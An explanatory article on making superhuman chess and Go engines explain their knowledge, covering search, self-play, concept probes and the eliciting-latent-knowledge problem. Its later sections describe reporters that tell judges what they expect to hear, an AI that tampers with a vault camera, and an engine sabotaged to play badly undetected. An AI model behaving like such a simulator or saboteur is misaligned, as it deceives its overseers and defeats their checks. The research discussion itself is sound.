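# Getting superhuman game engines to explain their board knowledge in natural language

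## What a game engine computes and why it gives no reasons

Chess and Go engines are programs that play board games, and the strongest have long been better than any human player. An engine takes a position and outputs a move, usually with a number for how well each side stands, but no explanation. Researchers have been trying to get engines to explain their moves in ordinary language so that players could learn from them. Board games are also a contained case of a more general problem, in which a machine's decisions rest on knowledge that the people relying on it do not have. Explanations are hard to get, first of all, because of what an engine computes and how it came to compute it.

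### Chess and Go positions

A chess position consists of the pieces on a board of 64 squares, the side to move, and a few facts not visible on the board, such as whether a king may still castle (a joint move of king and rook). Each square's name combines a column letter and a row number, from a1 in White's left-hand corner to h8 diagonally opposite. A player wins by checkmate, an attack on the enemy king that no legal move can stop. White has 20 possible first moves, and a player in the middle of a game usually has about 30.

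In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a grid, 19 by 19 in the full game. Stones do not move. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the opponent captures a group by occupying every empty point next to it. Much of the game depends on which groups live and which die. A group lives if it can enclose two separate empty points, called eyes, because the opponent cannot fill both at once. A group that cannot avoid capture is dead, often long before the opponent takes it off the board. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes a scoring system in which each player gets one point for every intersection they occupy or surround at the end, and the second player gets a bonus, typically 7.5 points, for moving second.

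No program can follow every line of play to the end. A Go player starts with a choice of 361 points and a game can last 300 moves, so Eric Jang's rough estimate on the Dwarkesh Podcast is that a complete tree of continuations would have 361^300 branches. An engine therefore needs a way to judge a position without playing it out and a way to ignore most moves.

### Policy, value and search

AlphaZero, which Google's DeepMind introduced in 2017, uses one neural network both to suggest moves and to evaluate positions. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) defines the network as (p, v) = f(s), where s is the position. The policy, p, gives a probability for each move, and the value, v, estimates the final result on a scale where −1 is a loss, 0 a draw and +1 a win.

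The network computes p and v from s through a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The numbers that the inner layers produce for a particular position are the network's activations. The chess network that *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) examines has 15 layers with 768 numbers for each square, or about 49,000 per layer. Anything the network has computed about a position must be somewhere in these lists, but the entries are unlabeled.

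AlphaZero then improves on the network's first impression with Monte Carlo tree search, a procedure that builds a tree of continuations a little at a time. Each pass, or playout, starts from the current position and steps down the tree, always taking the move with the highest priority, until it reaches a position that the tree does not yet contain. The network evaluates that position, and the result goes into the averages of all the moves that led there. Wu gives the priority of a move in the Go engine KataGo, which follows the same plan, as

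V + 1.1 × P × √N / (1 + n)

where V is the average value found below the move so far, P is the policy's probability for it, n is the number of playouts that have gone through it, and N is the number that have gone through all the available moves together.

Suppose N is 100. One move has a policy probability of 0.60, 80 playouts and an average of 0.10. Another has a policy probability of 0.05, four playouts and an average of 0.30. The first scores 0.18 and the second 0.41, so the next playout goes to the second move despite its low policy probability. When the search ends, the engine plays the move with the most playouts. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) describes this rule for Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine of the same type. The choice therefore results from hundreds or thousands of small comparisons, none of which resembles a reason that a player would give.

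### Learning by self-play

AlphaZero has no human teacher. Its network starts with random parameters, and its developers supply the rules of the game and no other knowledge of it. The program plays against itself, searching before every move, and each finished game yields training data: the positions, the share of playouts that the search gave to each move (π), and the eventual result (z). Training then adjusts the network's parameters, θ, to reduce the quantity

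l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term of the loss penalises a value that differs from the game's result. The second penalises a policy that differs from the search's, and the last keeps the parameters small. The improved network then guides the searches in the next games, which makes them better. Silver and colleagues report that in chess, AlphaZero overtook the leading conventional program after four hours of this training, with 5,000 specialised processors generating the games.

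The formula is also why the trained network gives no reasons for its moves. Its terms concern only moves, results and the size of the parameters. A network that chose good moves using considerations no person could put into words would score just as well as one whose considerations matched a grandmaster's, so training does not favor the second.

### The engines and their strength

Claims about playing strength nearly always come as Elo ratings. The scale converts the difference D between two players' ratings into an expected score, with a win counting 1 and a draw ½:

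E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

For a player rated 200 points above the opponent, this gives 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.5)), or about 0.76, so the stronger player should score about 76 points in 100 games. Only rating differences within one pool of players are meaningful. According to the FAQ of the Stockfish project, which develops the best-known chess engine, version 15.1 was rated above 4000 on some lists. The Computer Chess Index (2026) lists the same version between 3488 and 3611, depending on the time allowed for play.

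AlphaZero is now mainly of historical interest because DeepMind never released it. It learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi with one algorithm but a separate network for each. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), a network trained for chess cannot play Go well. In its 100-game chess match against Stockfish in 2017, AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none, which corresponds to a lead of about 100 Elo points. It examined 80,000 positions per second, while Stockfish examined 70 million.

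Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is a public recreation of AlphaZero for chess. Its value output has three parts, for win, draw and loss. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that a new network design added over 100 Elo points to Leela, and that engines with this design won three online tournaments in which Stockfish also competed.

Leela can also play without search, by taking the move its policy ranks highest. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) reports a tournament among chess programs in which Leela's policy alone rated 2292 and Leela with 400 playouts per move rated 2858. By the formula above, the version with search should score about 96% against the version without. A good part of the reason for the engine's move may therefore be in the search tree, and an explanation of the policy alone would miss it.

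Stockfish comes from an older family. It uses alpha-beta search, which assumes the best reply by each side and discards branches that cannot affect the outcome. In 2016 its evaluation was a weighted sum of features that people had designed, such as material, pawn structure and king safety, so a reader could see which feature had moved the score. Stockfish has since replaced that sum with a small, very fast neural network that has no such readable terms, and the engine is stronger than ever. The project's Stockfish 19 release notes (2026) say that a Leela network rescored all of the hundreds of billions of positions used in training. Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* reports that Stockfish beat a newcomer, Reckless, by 59 to 41 in the Top Chess Engine Championship final that ended in April 2026. Leela had lost the previous season's final.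 The Stockfish FAQ calls it almost impossible to place the engine on a human scale, because a person would first have to score a handful of wins and draws against it.

David Wu developed the Go engine KataGo and trained its original version by self-play in 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics processors. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) calls it the strongest Go system publicly available at the time. Training continues, and in July 2026 the KataGo project released its first version with transformer networks, the type of design that language models use. The project describes these networks as stronger than all its earlier ones. Besides policy and value, KataGo predicts the final score and which player will end up owning each point of the board. Wu added these outputs to speed up learning, because a win or loss alone does not show which part of the board the network had misjudged.

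### One position, and what comes out

A programming tutorial, *Writing a Universal Chess Interface (UCI) Client in Java* (2021), puts a late-game position to Stockfish. White has a king on h1, a rook on e6 and six pawns. Black has a king on f4, a rook on d2 and only two pawns, and it is Black's turn. After 40 milliseconds the engine returns the following, apart from some technical counters:

| Output | Meaning |
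|---|---|
| score mate 3 | Black can force checkmate in three moves |
| pv f4g3 e6e4 d2d1 e4e1 d1e1 | The expected moves for both sides, each written as a starting square and a destination |
| bestmove f4g3 | Black should move the king from f4 to g3 |
| nodes 143187 | The number of positions searched |

The second line is the principal variation, the sequence of best moves the engine expects from both sides. A chess teacher would instead explain that White is four pawns ahead, but when the black king reaches g3 it guards g2 and h2, which traps the white king on its first row. A rook check along that row then leads to checkmate, which White can only delay, for instance by blocking with the rook. A competent player can reconstruct this explanation from the five moves, but the output does not contain it. Reconstruction is much harder in a quiet position, where the principal variation ends with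 nothing captured and no king in danger.

Most positions have no forced mate, and for these Stockfish gives a score in centipawns, traditionally hundredths of a pawn. Lucidar's *How to use Stockfish in command line* reproduces a session in which Stockfish searched one move ahead from the starting position and returned a knight move with a score of 2. The conversion from centipawns to winning chances varies. According to the Stockfish FAQ, a score of +1.00, or 100 centipawns, now means a 50% chance of winning in games between equal copies of the engine. Ruoss and colleagues use a formula from the chess site Lichess, win% = 100 / (1 + exp(−0.00368208 × centipawns)), which gives 59% for the same score. A University at Buffalo summary notes that a program can rescale its evaluations in any way that keeps the moves in the same order.

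Percentages are easier to read but don't explain any better why one move beats another. In an illustration from Ruoss and colleagues, Stockfish's estimates for a single board are 48% for moving the pawn from e2 to e3, 53% for moving it to e4, and 62% for moving the queen from d1 to f3. The queen move scores much higher, but the percentages don't show whether that is because it attacks something or because it meets a threat. A network like Leela's would add a probability for every legal move, also without reasons.

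Go players are in a similar situation. The PyPI page *Go/Baduk/Weiqi playing and teaching app with a variety of AIs* describes a program that displays KataGo's preferred moves, coloured by the points each is expected to lose, along with the principal variation, the raw policy and a map of expected territory. The map can show that a group is effectively dead, but not whether it lacks a second eye or loses a race to capture a neighbouring group, which is what a student would want to know.

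### Where the words would have to come from

Chess websites label moves as blunders or brilliancies, but according to the Stockfish FAQ, the sites add these labels themselves, based on the engine's scores. A language model can write whole sentences about a position without having computed anything about it. Such a model is a neural network that developers train to predict the next piece of a text from what came before. Its training text includes game records and commentary, and the training rewards sentences of the kind people write about chess, such as "White has pressure on the kingside", which suits thousands of positions.

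Early models show how much the two abilities can differ. In a comparison that Monroe and colleagues include, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 picked the move that a human player had actually made in 53.7% of positions, compared with 57.1% for their own specialised network. It had learned a good deal about which moves people play. Yet a version of GPT-3.5 rated only 1755 against other programs on Lichess when Ruoss and colleagues tested it, while their largest chess network, with a tiny fraction of the parameters, rated 2299. They left out GPT-4 because an earlier experiment had found that it struggled to complete games without making illegal moves. Later models may play far better, but a fluent comment from one still wouldn't prove that the model had used its playing ability, or calculated anything, to produce it.

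The engine's network has outputs for moves and results but not for sentences. Its training never connected patterns of activations with words such as "pin" or "initiative", even if it contains patterns that a player would call by those names. Anyone who wants an explanation has to make that connection from outside, using the moves and scores the engine prints, the tree it searched, or the activations themselves.

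## Deciding what the engine should be asked to explain

A request to explain a position can mean several things, and a method that answers one question may not answer another. Suppose KataGo recommends a Black move next to a group of seven white stones. A student might ask whether the white group is alive as it stands, what happens if Black plays elsewhere and White gets the next move there, or why KataGo ranks this move above another that damages the same group. A professional can answer most of these questions alone, but may want to know whether the choice depends on a pattern that Go players have never noticed.

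| Target | Example | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about the board | Is this group alive? | The answer matches the group's real status, or at least the network's best estimate of it |
| Consequences of moves | What happens if Black plays elsewhere? | Strong play by both sides leads to the result in the answer |
| Reasons for the network's choice | Why this move and not that one? | The considerations in the answer produced the choice, so that removing them would change it |
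| Ideas people lack | Is there a pattern here that professionals don't recognise? | People who learn the idea judge or play new positions better |

Facts and consequences do not depend on the engine, so a strong player or a long search can often check them by playing the position out. A reason is harder to check. The statement "the move kills the group" can be true of the board but wrong about why the network chose the move, if it would have picked the same move with the group already dead. Researchers call an explanation faithful when it gives the considerations that actually produced the move, and testing this requires experiments on the network. Even a true and faithful explanation of a new idea may not be enough, because players may lack the concepts they need to use it.

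### A challenge to know everything the best Go program knows

The most ambitious version of the task covers all four targets. In *Challenge*, a May 2021 post on a forum for AI safety research, Daniel Filan asked readers to learn everything that the best available Go program, then KataGo, knew about Go. Readers who found KataGo too hard to understand could build their own program, but it also had to be the best. They had to understand the current best program, or a version about as strong, because Filan wanted understanding to keep up with the pace of AI development. Anyone who understood a program that had been the best at some point after the post appeared would earn a "silver medal".

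Filan said that someone who met the challenge should be able to predict, without running the program, how it would respond to an unfamiliar strategy, such as an opponent copying its moves on the opposite side of the board. They should also be able to write a new program that plays just like the original without copying all its numbers. Filan chose Go partly because its programs plan, whereas most work on understanding networks had dealt with perception. He also saw it as an advantage that anyone attempting the challenge would have to work out what it means for a network to know something, though many who replied thought he should have worked this out first.

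### The dispute over "know"

Part of the disagreement was about how much an explanation would have to contain. A commenter called interstice suggested that much of a Go program's knowledge could be a weighted sum of 20,000 features of the board that happens to predict who wins. Those weights may have no shorter description, so a person might need all of them to play as well as the program. Another commenter mentioned chess endgame tables, databases that give the correct result for every position with only a few pieces left. The procedure for building such a table is easy to understand, but understanding it does not enable anyone to play endgames as well as the table does.

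Donald Hobson added that a similar program trained from a different random start would play about as well but choose different moves in many positions. An exact copy therefore has to reproduce some accidents of training that nobody could derive from the principles of Go. Filan answered that he would also be happy with an inexact description that captured the relevant details.

The commenter Nisan proposed a more modest goal, a question-answering system that correctly explains any game, move, position or principle as the program understands it. No person would have to hold all the knowledge at once. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, also favoured this "lazy" reading and noted that endgame tables then cause little trouble, since the system only has to report that a given position is a win for White. Adam Shimi pointed out that somebody still has to ask a relevant question. This matters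 most for ideas that players have never thought of, since they are unlikely to ask about them. Nisan also suggested seeing whether one could compress the program's knowledge into a one-year course for professionals, leaving out information that isn't really knowledge and teaching the rest through concepts they already have.

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, doubted that sentences could express the knowledge. He compared what a trained AlphaZero network knows about Go to what a dog knows about running, and he thought it wildly unmanageable to turn even a human athlete's instincts into a set of propositions. Filan replied that the propositions should cover the instincts but could take the form "it's a good idea to do x in case y". To Ngo this sounded like reviving old-fashioned AI, in which programmers wrote out rules by hand. He said he was being unusually critical because several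 AI safety plans had come to rely on very optimistic expectations about understanding networks, and he wanted people to defend that assumption. Filan granted that the project would need a massive, heroic effort and said he would be surprised if it took less than ten person-years. He also said that he had no private reason to think it more plausible than it looked, and that his thoughts had not settled.

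Ngo's objection is strong against a complete written account of the engine's knowledge. If "in case y" has to list thousands of features, the rule may be correct but useless to a reader. The objection is weaker against a single question about a single position, because the network may have determined whether a particular group is alive even if its knowledge as a whole has no short summary.

Filan and Ngo also disagreed about whether a program knows what it would learn by training itself. A commenter called ESRogs imagined a program that starts with nothing, trains itself for a million years, and only then plays its first move. Filan said that this program knows whatever the trained network knows, as well as the rules. Ngo disagreed. He defined knowing something as having a mental model that fits reality fairly well and from which one can fairly easily extract that thing. The words "fairly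 easily" matter for game engines because, in principle, every fact about Go can be derived from the rules given unlimited time. Without some such limit, a program that contained only the rules would already know everything about the game.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) offers criteria that work well enough for experiments. Latent knowledge is what a system's internal computation has established but does not appear in its outputs. Under the paper's main criteria, a Go network knows that a group is dead if the question has a clear answer, some feature of the network's computation reliably tracks the group's status, and that tracking improves the network's performance. Christiano and colleagues do not offer this as a definition of knowledge, and they leave doubtful cases to human judgment.

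### Asking about positions that the judges cannot judge

A question-answering system is only useful if its answers are right even when nobody can check them. Christiano's *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* (2021) proposes a way to test this. The experimenter starts with one system that has learned both to play Go and to answer questions in English, though keeping the two abilities connected is itself a problem. The experimenter then trains the system further on questions about Go, such as whether a group is alive, which stone breaks a ladder, or what threats a player has in a ko fight. In a ladder, one player chases the other's stones diagonally across the board, and the chase can fail if it runs into another stone. In a ko, the players could retake single stones from each other forever, so the rules make a player move elsewhere before retaking, and that move is usually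 a threat.

During training, the experimenter rewards correct answers in some of these categories, say ladders and life and death. In another category, say ko threats, the experimenter has no correct answers and rewards only plausible ones. Someone who cannot judge a ko fight can still reject an off-topic answer. After training, strong players check the answers about ko. Ko questions may simply be harder than the others, so Christiano recommends comparing the system with a second one that was trained on correct answers about ko.

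Christiano prefers three to five categories of questions to a thousand because he expects the real problem to divide into only a few. People can answer some questions immediately and others with careful thought. On a third group, even careful people make mistakes, but a thorough analysis can catch them. People never get the last group right, and a system would have to generalize honesty to those questions after only a few comparable jumps between categories. His main example was a language model answering questions about French sentences, where he put the chance of a strong positive result at about 50%. Such a model was probably trained on many honest answers about French, which could make honesty look easier to learn than it is. A game-playing system with no prior training on text about its game would be a fairer test.

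A commenter on *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* objected that rewarding plausibility would make answers much more plausible but only somewhat more correct, and so might hide the problem without removing it. Strong players would notice this in the experiment, but the objection still holds for the situation the experiment is meant to imitate, where there are no stronger players to ask.

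Christiano returned to Go when a reader asked whether an AlphaZero that could explain its moves would count as progress on eliciting latent knowledge. He thought it was a fine model for many parts of the problem, though he had reservations about board games. He also described what the system should and should not have to do.

Christiano wanted judges who are much worse at Go than the engine, most likely amateurs of about 10 kyu or weaker. (Kyu grades count down as players improve, and 10 kyu is a modest club level.) The long-run concern is a system with far more knowledge than its human supervisors, and expert judges would narrow the gap that makes the experiment relevant. He also wanted this gap to exist when the value network evaluates a position once, without search. Even then, computation can answer many Go questions. Two copies of a system could argue about a group of stones by showing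 how each would continue, and an amateur might be able to decide between them. Christiano would allow such methods until someone found a case where they failed, and he thought the judges might have to be fairly weak before such a case appeared.

The questions were to cover only concepts the judges already have. Only human answers and explanations tie a word like "alive" to something on the board. The network may have no latent knowledge that would mean anything to a person who knows nothing about Go, and teaching that person the game is a separate task. Similarly, Christiano and colleagues do not require an AI that has a model of viruses to explain viruses to people who believe that miasma, or bad air, causes flu.

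Christiano also did not expect the system to say why it had chosen a move. He wanted it to report important facts about the board, and about the positions it considered during search, that the judges could not have worked out for themselves. Such facts also make better test questions than the network's reasons. Whether a group is alive or dead does not depend on what happened inside the network, but a claim about the network's reasons does, so skill at Go cannot confirm it. Leaving out reasons limits what the questions can detect, however. The same reader asked about an AlphaZero that someone had sabotaged to play badly in certain situations, and Christiano did not think this kind of questioning could detect the sabotage.

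### Direct translators and human simulators

Christiano and colleagues explain how a system could do perfectly in training and still mislead its users. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond and predicts what a camera in the vault will show. If a planned action would tamper with the camera, the AI must account for the tampering to predict the picture correctly, even though a person watching it would notice nothing. The developers therefore add a component, the reporter, and train it to answer questions about the vault in cases simple enough for people to judge.

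Training could produce a reporter that is a direct translator, which puts what the network has established into human terms, or a human simulator, which answers with what a human judge would conclude from the visible evidence. When asked about a group in Go, a direct translator would base its answer on whatever in the activations tracks the group's status, while a human simulator would predict, say, a 10-kyu player's verdict. In positions that the player judges correctly, nobody could tell the two apart by their answers.

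To see how labels affect the outcome, suppose amateurs judge whether 1,000 groups are alive and get 900 right. Each of the other 100 groups depends on a false eye, which the amateurs count as real. A false eye is a point that looks like an eye but that its owner will eventually have to fill. Assume the network has the correct status of all 1,000 groups and the human simulator predicts the amateurs perfectly.

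| | Human simulator | Direct translator |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with all 1,000 labels | 1,000 | 900 |
| Agreement with the 900 correct labels | 900 | 900 |
| Correct answers about all 1,000 groups | 900 | 1,000 |

Training rewards agreement with the labels, so on the full set it favours the human simulator, even though the direct translator is right more often. If a professional removes the 100 mistaken labels, both reporters match every label that remains, and training favours neither.

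Which reporter emerges then depends on other features of the training, such as a tendency to find simple solutions. That tendency may not favor the direct translator, because an amateur's way of judging groups might fit into a short program, while the route from the network's activations to the word "alive" could be long and complicated. If the professional corrected the 100 labels instead of discarding them, a simulator of the amateurs would do worse than the direct translator. But a simulator of the professional would match all 1,000 labels, so the labels would not rule it out, and it would give wrong answers in positions that professionals misjudge.

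The human simulator has an advantage on the full set only because it can predict the amateurs' mistakes. If the amateurs had pressed the wrong button at random for one group in ten, the best guess at any label would be the group's true status, which would match the label 90% of the time. A human simulator would then give the same answers as a direct translator.

A reporter that needs 10,000 examples can tolerate only an error rate well below one in 10,000. Christiano and colleagues suggest several ways to limit the damage from bad labels, such as penalising an answer only when a judge is confident that it is wrong, or training another AI to point out how the judge might be mistaken. They still regard the tie as the more fundamental obstacle, because it remains even when every label is correct.

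*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tries to get around the problem in language models by varying the quality of oversight during training and telling the model which quality applies. The aim is to later request answers that would satisfy an ideal evaluator. In the Go experiment, each label would come with the judge's grade, and a user would ask for an answer fit for a judge stronger than any in the training data. This would work only if the model had learned how answers change as judges improve and could continue the trend past the strongest judge it was trained on.

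### The problem in causal influence diagrams

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove general results about both flawed and perfect labels. They use causal influence diagrams, which are graphs of facts, decisions and rewards with arrows for what influences what. An arrow into a decision means that whoever makes the decision has that piece of information. For the Go experiment, let Y be the group's real status, D the system's answer, E the judge's verdict and U the reward. The judge has no direct access to Y, so no arrow runs straight from Y to U, and the reward depends on whether the answer agrees with the verdict:

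U = 1 if D = E, and U = 0 otherwise

An answer is truthful if it equals Y. It is honest if it is the value that the system itself considers most probable. If o stands for what the system observes and Pr for its own probabilities, the answer a is honest when

Pr(Y = a | o) ≥ Pr(Y = y | o) for every possible value y

A system that gives a group a 70% chance of being alive is honest if it answers "alive", even if the group turns out to be dead. Friedl and colleagues prove that, under some technical conditions, honest and truthful answers are the same for a system with enough capability and information. If developers could always recognise true answers, they could therefore reward honesty by rewarding truth.

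Their theorem about flawed labels concerns learnable mistakes, which are cases where the best prediction of the judge's verdict differs from the best prediction of the truth. The false eyes are an example. If the judge makes such mistakes during training, every system that gives the best-rewarded answers simulates the judge and is dishonest.

With perfect labels the result is weaker. If the judge makes no mistakes in training but would make some in other situations, and the training method is indifferent between systems that do equally well in training, then it may produce a simulator. To prove this, Friedl and colleagues compare a system that aims to give true answers with one that aims to agree with the judge. The two systems behave differently where the judge errs but identically in every training case, so the feedback cannot distinguish them.

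The "impossibility" in the title therefore means that no guarantee is possible. The theorem does not establish how often training would produce a simulator, so Christiano's experiment could still give a good result. Go also does not fit the formal setting exactly. Friedl and colleagues assume that everyone makes the best possible use of what they know, but an amateur who can see the whole board and knows the rules has all the information that determines the group's status and still cannot work it out. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the system and its developers share one set of variables, and that each question asks for the value of one of them. Those assumptions exclude questions about a network's reasons or about ideas that people lack.

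The theorem does not cover training methods that select one system over another on some other basis. For example, a method that used the network's activations might favour a direct translator over a human simulator that gives identical answers. Friedl and colleagues suggest feedback from such methods as a subject for future work. Such a method would first have to find something in the activations that corresponds to "alive". Christiano and colleagues warn that when a familiar concept is a very complicated function of a network's internals, a reporter can easily make up the structure that researchers are looking for.

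## Testing whether the network represents concepts people already have

Researchers usually look for a concept such as "alive" in a network's activations by training a probe, a small model that receives the activations for a position and predicts whether the concept applies there. If a very simple probe predicts well on new positions, the network has probably computed something close to the concept.

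### How a linear probe works

*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) set out a procedure that later chess studies have followed. The experimenter starts with a concept that can be defined exactly, such as a pinned pawn, which shields its king from an enemy piece and so cannot leave the line of attack. The experimenter then writes a function c that equals 1 if the player to move has such a pawn and 0 otherwise. Other concepts take a range of values, such as the difference between the two players' pawn counts.

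The experimenter then collects many thousands of positions, computes c for each, runs the network on them and records the activations z at one layer. The network's own parameters stay fixed. Only the probe learns, and for a yes-or-no concept it has the form

g(z) = σ(w · z + b)

The probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and a constant b, and uses σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) to turn the total into a number between 0 and 1. For a concept with a range of values, the probe leaves out σ. Training chooses the weights that minimise

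L(g(z), c) + λ(|w₁| + |w₂| + …)

L measures how far the probe's predictions are from the labels. The second term penalizes every weight, so weights that contribute little shrink to zero and the probe becomes sparse, meaning it relies on relatively few activations. The experimenter chooses λ, the strength of the penalty, by trying several values on positions set aside for this purpose.

The trained weights define a direction in the space of activations. Researchers call a direction that corresponds to one idea a concept vector. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) look for concept vectors that don't match any idea people already have.

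A good score on new positions needs to be compared with the scores of other probes. A probe trained on the raw board input shows how much a weighted sum can predict without the network. A probe trained on a copy of the network with random parameters shows how much of the score comes from just mixing the input into thousands of numbers, which can make some concepts easier to read. A probe trained on random labels should fail, and if it doesn't, something is wrong with the test. Repeating the procedure at every layer shows where in the network the concept becomes readable, and repeating it on checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved during training, shows when during training this happens.

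### When 85% accuracy means little

Raw accuracy is easy to misread when a concept is rare. Suppose 200 of 1,000 test positions contain a pinned pawn.

| | Pins found, of 200 | False alarms, of 800 | Accuracy | Average of the accuracies with and without pins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "no pin" | 0 | 0 | 80% | 50% |
| Cautious probe | 50 | 0 | 85% | 62.5% |
| Even-handed probe | 170 | 120 | 85% | 85% |

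A rule that ignores the board is 80% accurate. The cautious probe is only five points more accurate and misses three quarters of the pins, yet the even-handed probe, which finds most of them, has the same accuracy. The last column shows the difference between the two probes, as does the F1 score, which is twice the number of pins found divided by the sum of that doubled number, the false alarms and the missed pins. The F1 score is 0.40 for the cautious probe and 0.69 for the even-handed one.

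In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained small language models on the written moves of 16 million chess games, without giving them the board or the rules. Karvonen then trained a probe for each square to identify which of the 12 types of piece (six kinds in two colours) stood on it, or whether it was empty. The best probes were right about 99.6% of the time. Probes on a model with random parameters still reached about 75%, although a blind guess among the 13 options would be right only 8% of the time. At least half the squares on a chessboard are always empty, so a probe can be right at least half the time by always answering "empty". The larger random model's F1 scores reflect this, at 0.82 for empty squares but only about 0.48 for bishops, while the trained model of the same size scored above 0.98 in every category.

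McGrath and colleagues avoided the problem by using equal numbers of positions with and without each yes-or-no concept, and by scoring 50% accuracy as zero. For the other concepts, they reported r², the share of the variation in the labels that the probe accounts for.

### Familiar chess concepts in AlphaZero

McGrath and colleagues took some of the labels in the AlphaZero study from the readable terms that Stockfish 8 still had in its evaluation, such as material, mobility, king safety and threats. They also programmed 116 concepts themselves. They drew 100,000 games at random from ChessBase, an archive of human games, and removed duplicate positions. They trained most probes on 100,000 positions and tested each probe on 30,000 others. The smallest training set, for a rare concept, had 50,363 positions.

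AlphaZero was trained without human games, but probes found many of the human concepts tested in its network. Probes generally did badly on the raw input and on the untrained network, so the trained network itself must have made the concepts readable. For many concepts, scores changed little until about 32,000 of the million training steps. After that, they rose steeply over the first layers and levelled off at about the tenth of 20. An exception was whether the opponent could give checkmate in one move, for which probes kept improving throughout the network.

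Some of Stockfish's concepts became harder to find in AlphaZero's network as AlphaZero grew stronger. Stockfish's score for threats became easier to predict from the network during training and then harder, and after 100,000 steps its material score also became harder to predict from the later layers. A poor match doesn't necessarily mean that the network is missing something. When McGrath and colleagues looked at the largest errors of the probe for Stockfish's total score, they found 12 positions in which the probe favoured White much more than Stockfish did. In all 12, White could capture the black queen during an exchange. Stockfish's evaluation can ignore this because its search plays exchanges out. McGrath and colleagues suspect that AlphaZero's network has to account for some of this because its search may stop halfway through an exchange. Stockfish's score may therefore have been worse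 than the network's own assessment in those positions.

They also asked which concepts matter to AlphaZero's value output, v, by fitting the formula

v ≈ tanh(w · c + b)

where c is now a list of concept scores for the position and tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1. Using only piece counts, the weights approached the values that chess books give for the pieces after about 128,000 steps. With broader concepts, material and space began to count at 2,000 steps, while king safety, threats and mobility became important only from 32,000. Stockfish's score for imbalance, which concerns how combinations of pieces work together, received almost no weight in the end. Yet probes could read it in the early layers, though not in the last one. A concept can therefore be readable somewhere in the network and apparently contribute nothing to the evaluation.

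Vladimir Kramnik, world chess champion from 2000 to 2007 and a co-author of the study, approached the same question by studying AlphaZero's games. McGrath and colleagues ran matches between successive checkpoints at 16,000, 32,000, 64,000 and 128,000 training steps, and Kramnik assessed the games before seeing the other results. He thought the earliest version had only a crude grasp of material and lost pieces in complicated exchanges. In his view, the 32,000-step version had mastered material but misjudged attacks on the king, and by 128,000 steps AlphaZero was much better at telling which attacks would succeed. This order fits the one from the fitted weights. The assessment is one expert's impression, but he based it on the moves rather than on any probe.

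But familiar concepts probably leave much of the engine's choice of moves unexplained. In the Ruy Lopez, a common opening, many players regard two of Black's replies as equally good. Two of four training runs gave one reply a probability of around 90%, and the remaining two runs strongly preferred the other reply. King safety or mobility seems unlikely to explain such a difference between copies of the same program. McGrath and colleagues also automatically extracted recurring patterns from the activations, without naming any concepts beforehand, and most of the patterns from later layers remained unexplained.

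### Predicting the words of Go teachers

Programmed definitions work for pins and pawn counts, but Go players use many terms that nobody can define so exactly. In *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, Tomlin, He and Klein (2022) took their labels from written comments on games instead. They collected 10,000 games from the Go Teaching Ladder, where volunteers reviewed weaker players' games, and kept the 9,524 played on full-size boards. These games had 458,182 comments, typically 14 words long. For each position, the probes had to predict from a network's activations which of 30 Go terms the reviewer had used.

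For comparison, Tomlin and colleagues chose 60 control words such as "the", "good" and "hope". They also wrote programs to detect four patterns on the board: eyes, ladders, walls (four or more stones in a row) and cuts (moves that keep two groups from connecting).

One of the two networks had learned to imitate human moves from 228,000 games and played at the level of a strong amateur. The other was ELF OpenGo, an open-source engine trained by reinforcement learning like AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor for Go. The scores are areas under the ROC curve, which don't depend on how common a word is in the comments. Random guessing scores 0.50. A score of 0.73 for "atari", the threat to capture stones on the next move, means that a randomly chosen position whose comment contains the word has a 73% chance of getting a higher prediction than one whose comment does not.

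| Word | Meaning | Imitation network | ELF OpenGo |
|---|---|---|---|
| pincer | Attack on a stone that approaches a corner | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| ko | Repeated capture of single stones | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| atari | Threat to capture | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| alive | Safe from capture | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| up | Toward the centre of the board | 0.56 | 0.58 |

The Go terms were clearly more predictable than the control words overall, and more predictable from the trained imitation network than from a random copy of it. But the control word "opponents" scored 0.85 and 0.89, higher than "ko", probably because it tends to appear alongside certain Go concepts. A high score for one word is therefore weak evidence that the network represents that concept. "Fuseki" (the opening) scored about 0.85 in both networks, and it could be predicted fairly well by counting the stones on the board.

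Low scores are just as hard to interpret. Reviewers often don't mention an atari when both players can see it, and they sometimes discuss an atari that never happened. A probe trained on their comments learns to predict when a reviewer would mention atari, so it is a small-scale human simulator. The score for "alive" doesn't show that the networks are poor judges of life and death, because the label doesn't identify which group is meant. The programmed patterns, which have exact labels, averaged 0.96 for the imitation network and 0.98 for ELF OpenGo, compared with 0.68 and 0.70 for the terms from the comments.

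The two networks had similar scores, with a correlation of 0.97 across words and ELF OpenGo slightly ahead on most of them. The gaps were larger for "ko", "eye" and "atari", but Tomlin and colleagues do not attribute these to self-play. The networks receive different information about the board, including about ko and the empty points next to each group. The much weaker imitation network did nearly as well as ELF OpenGo, which means these probes mostly detected things a good amateur knows.

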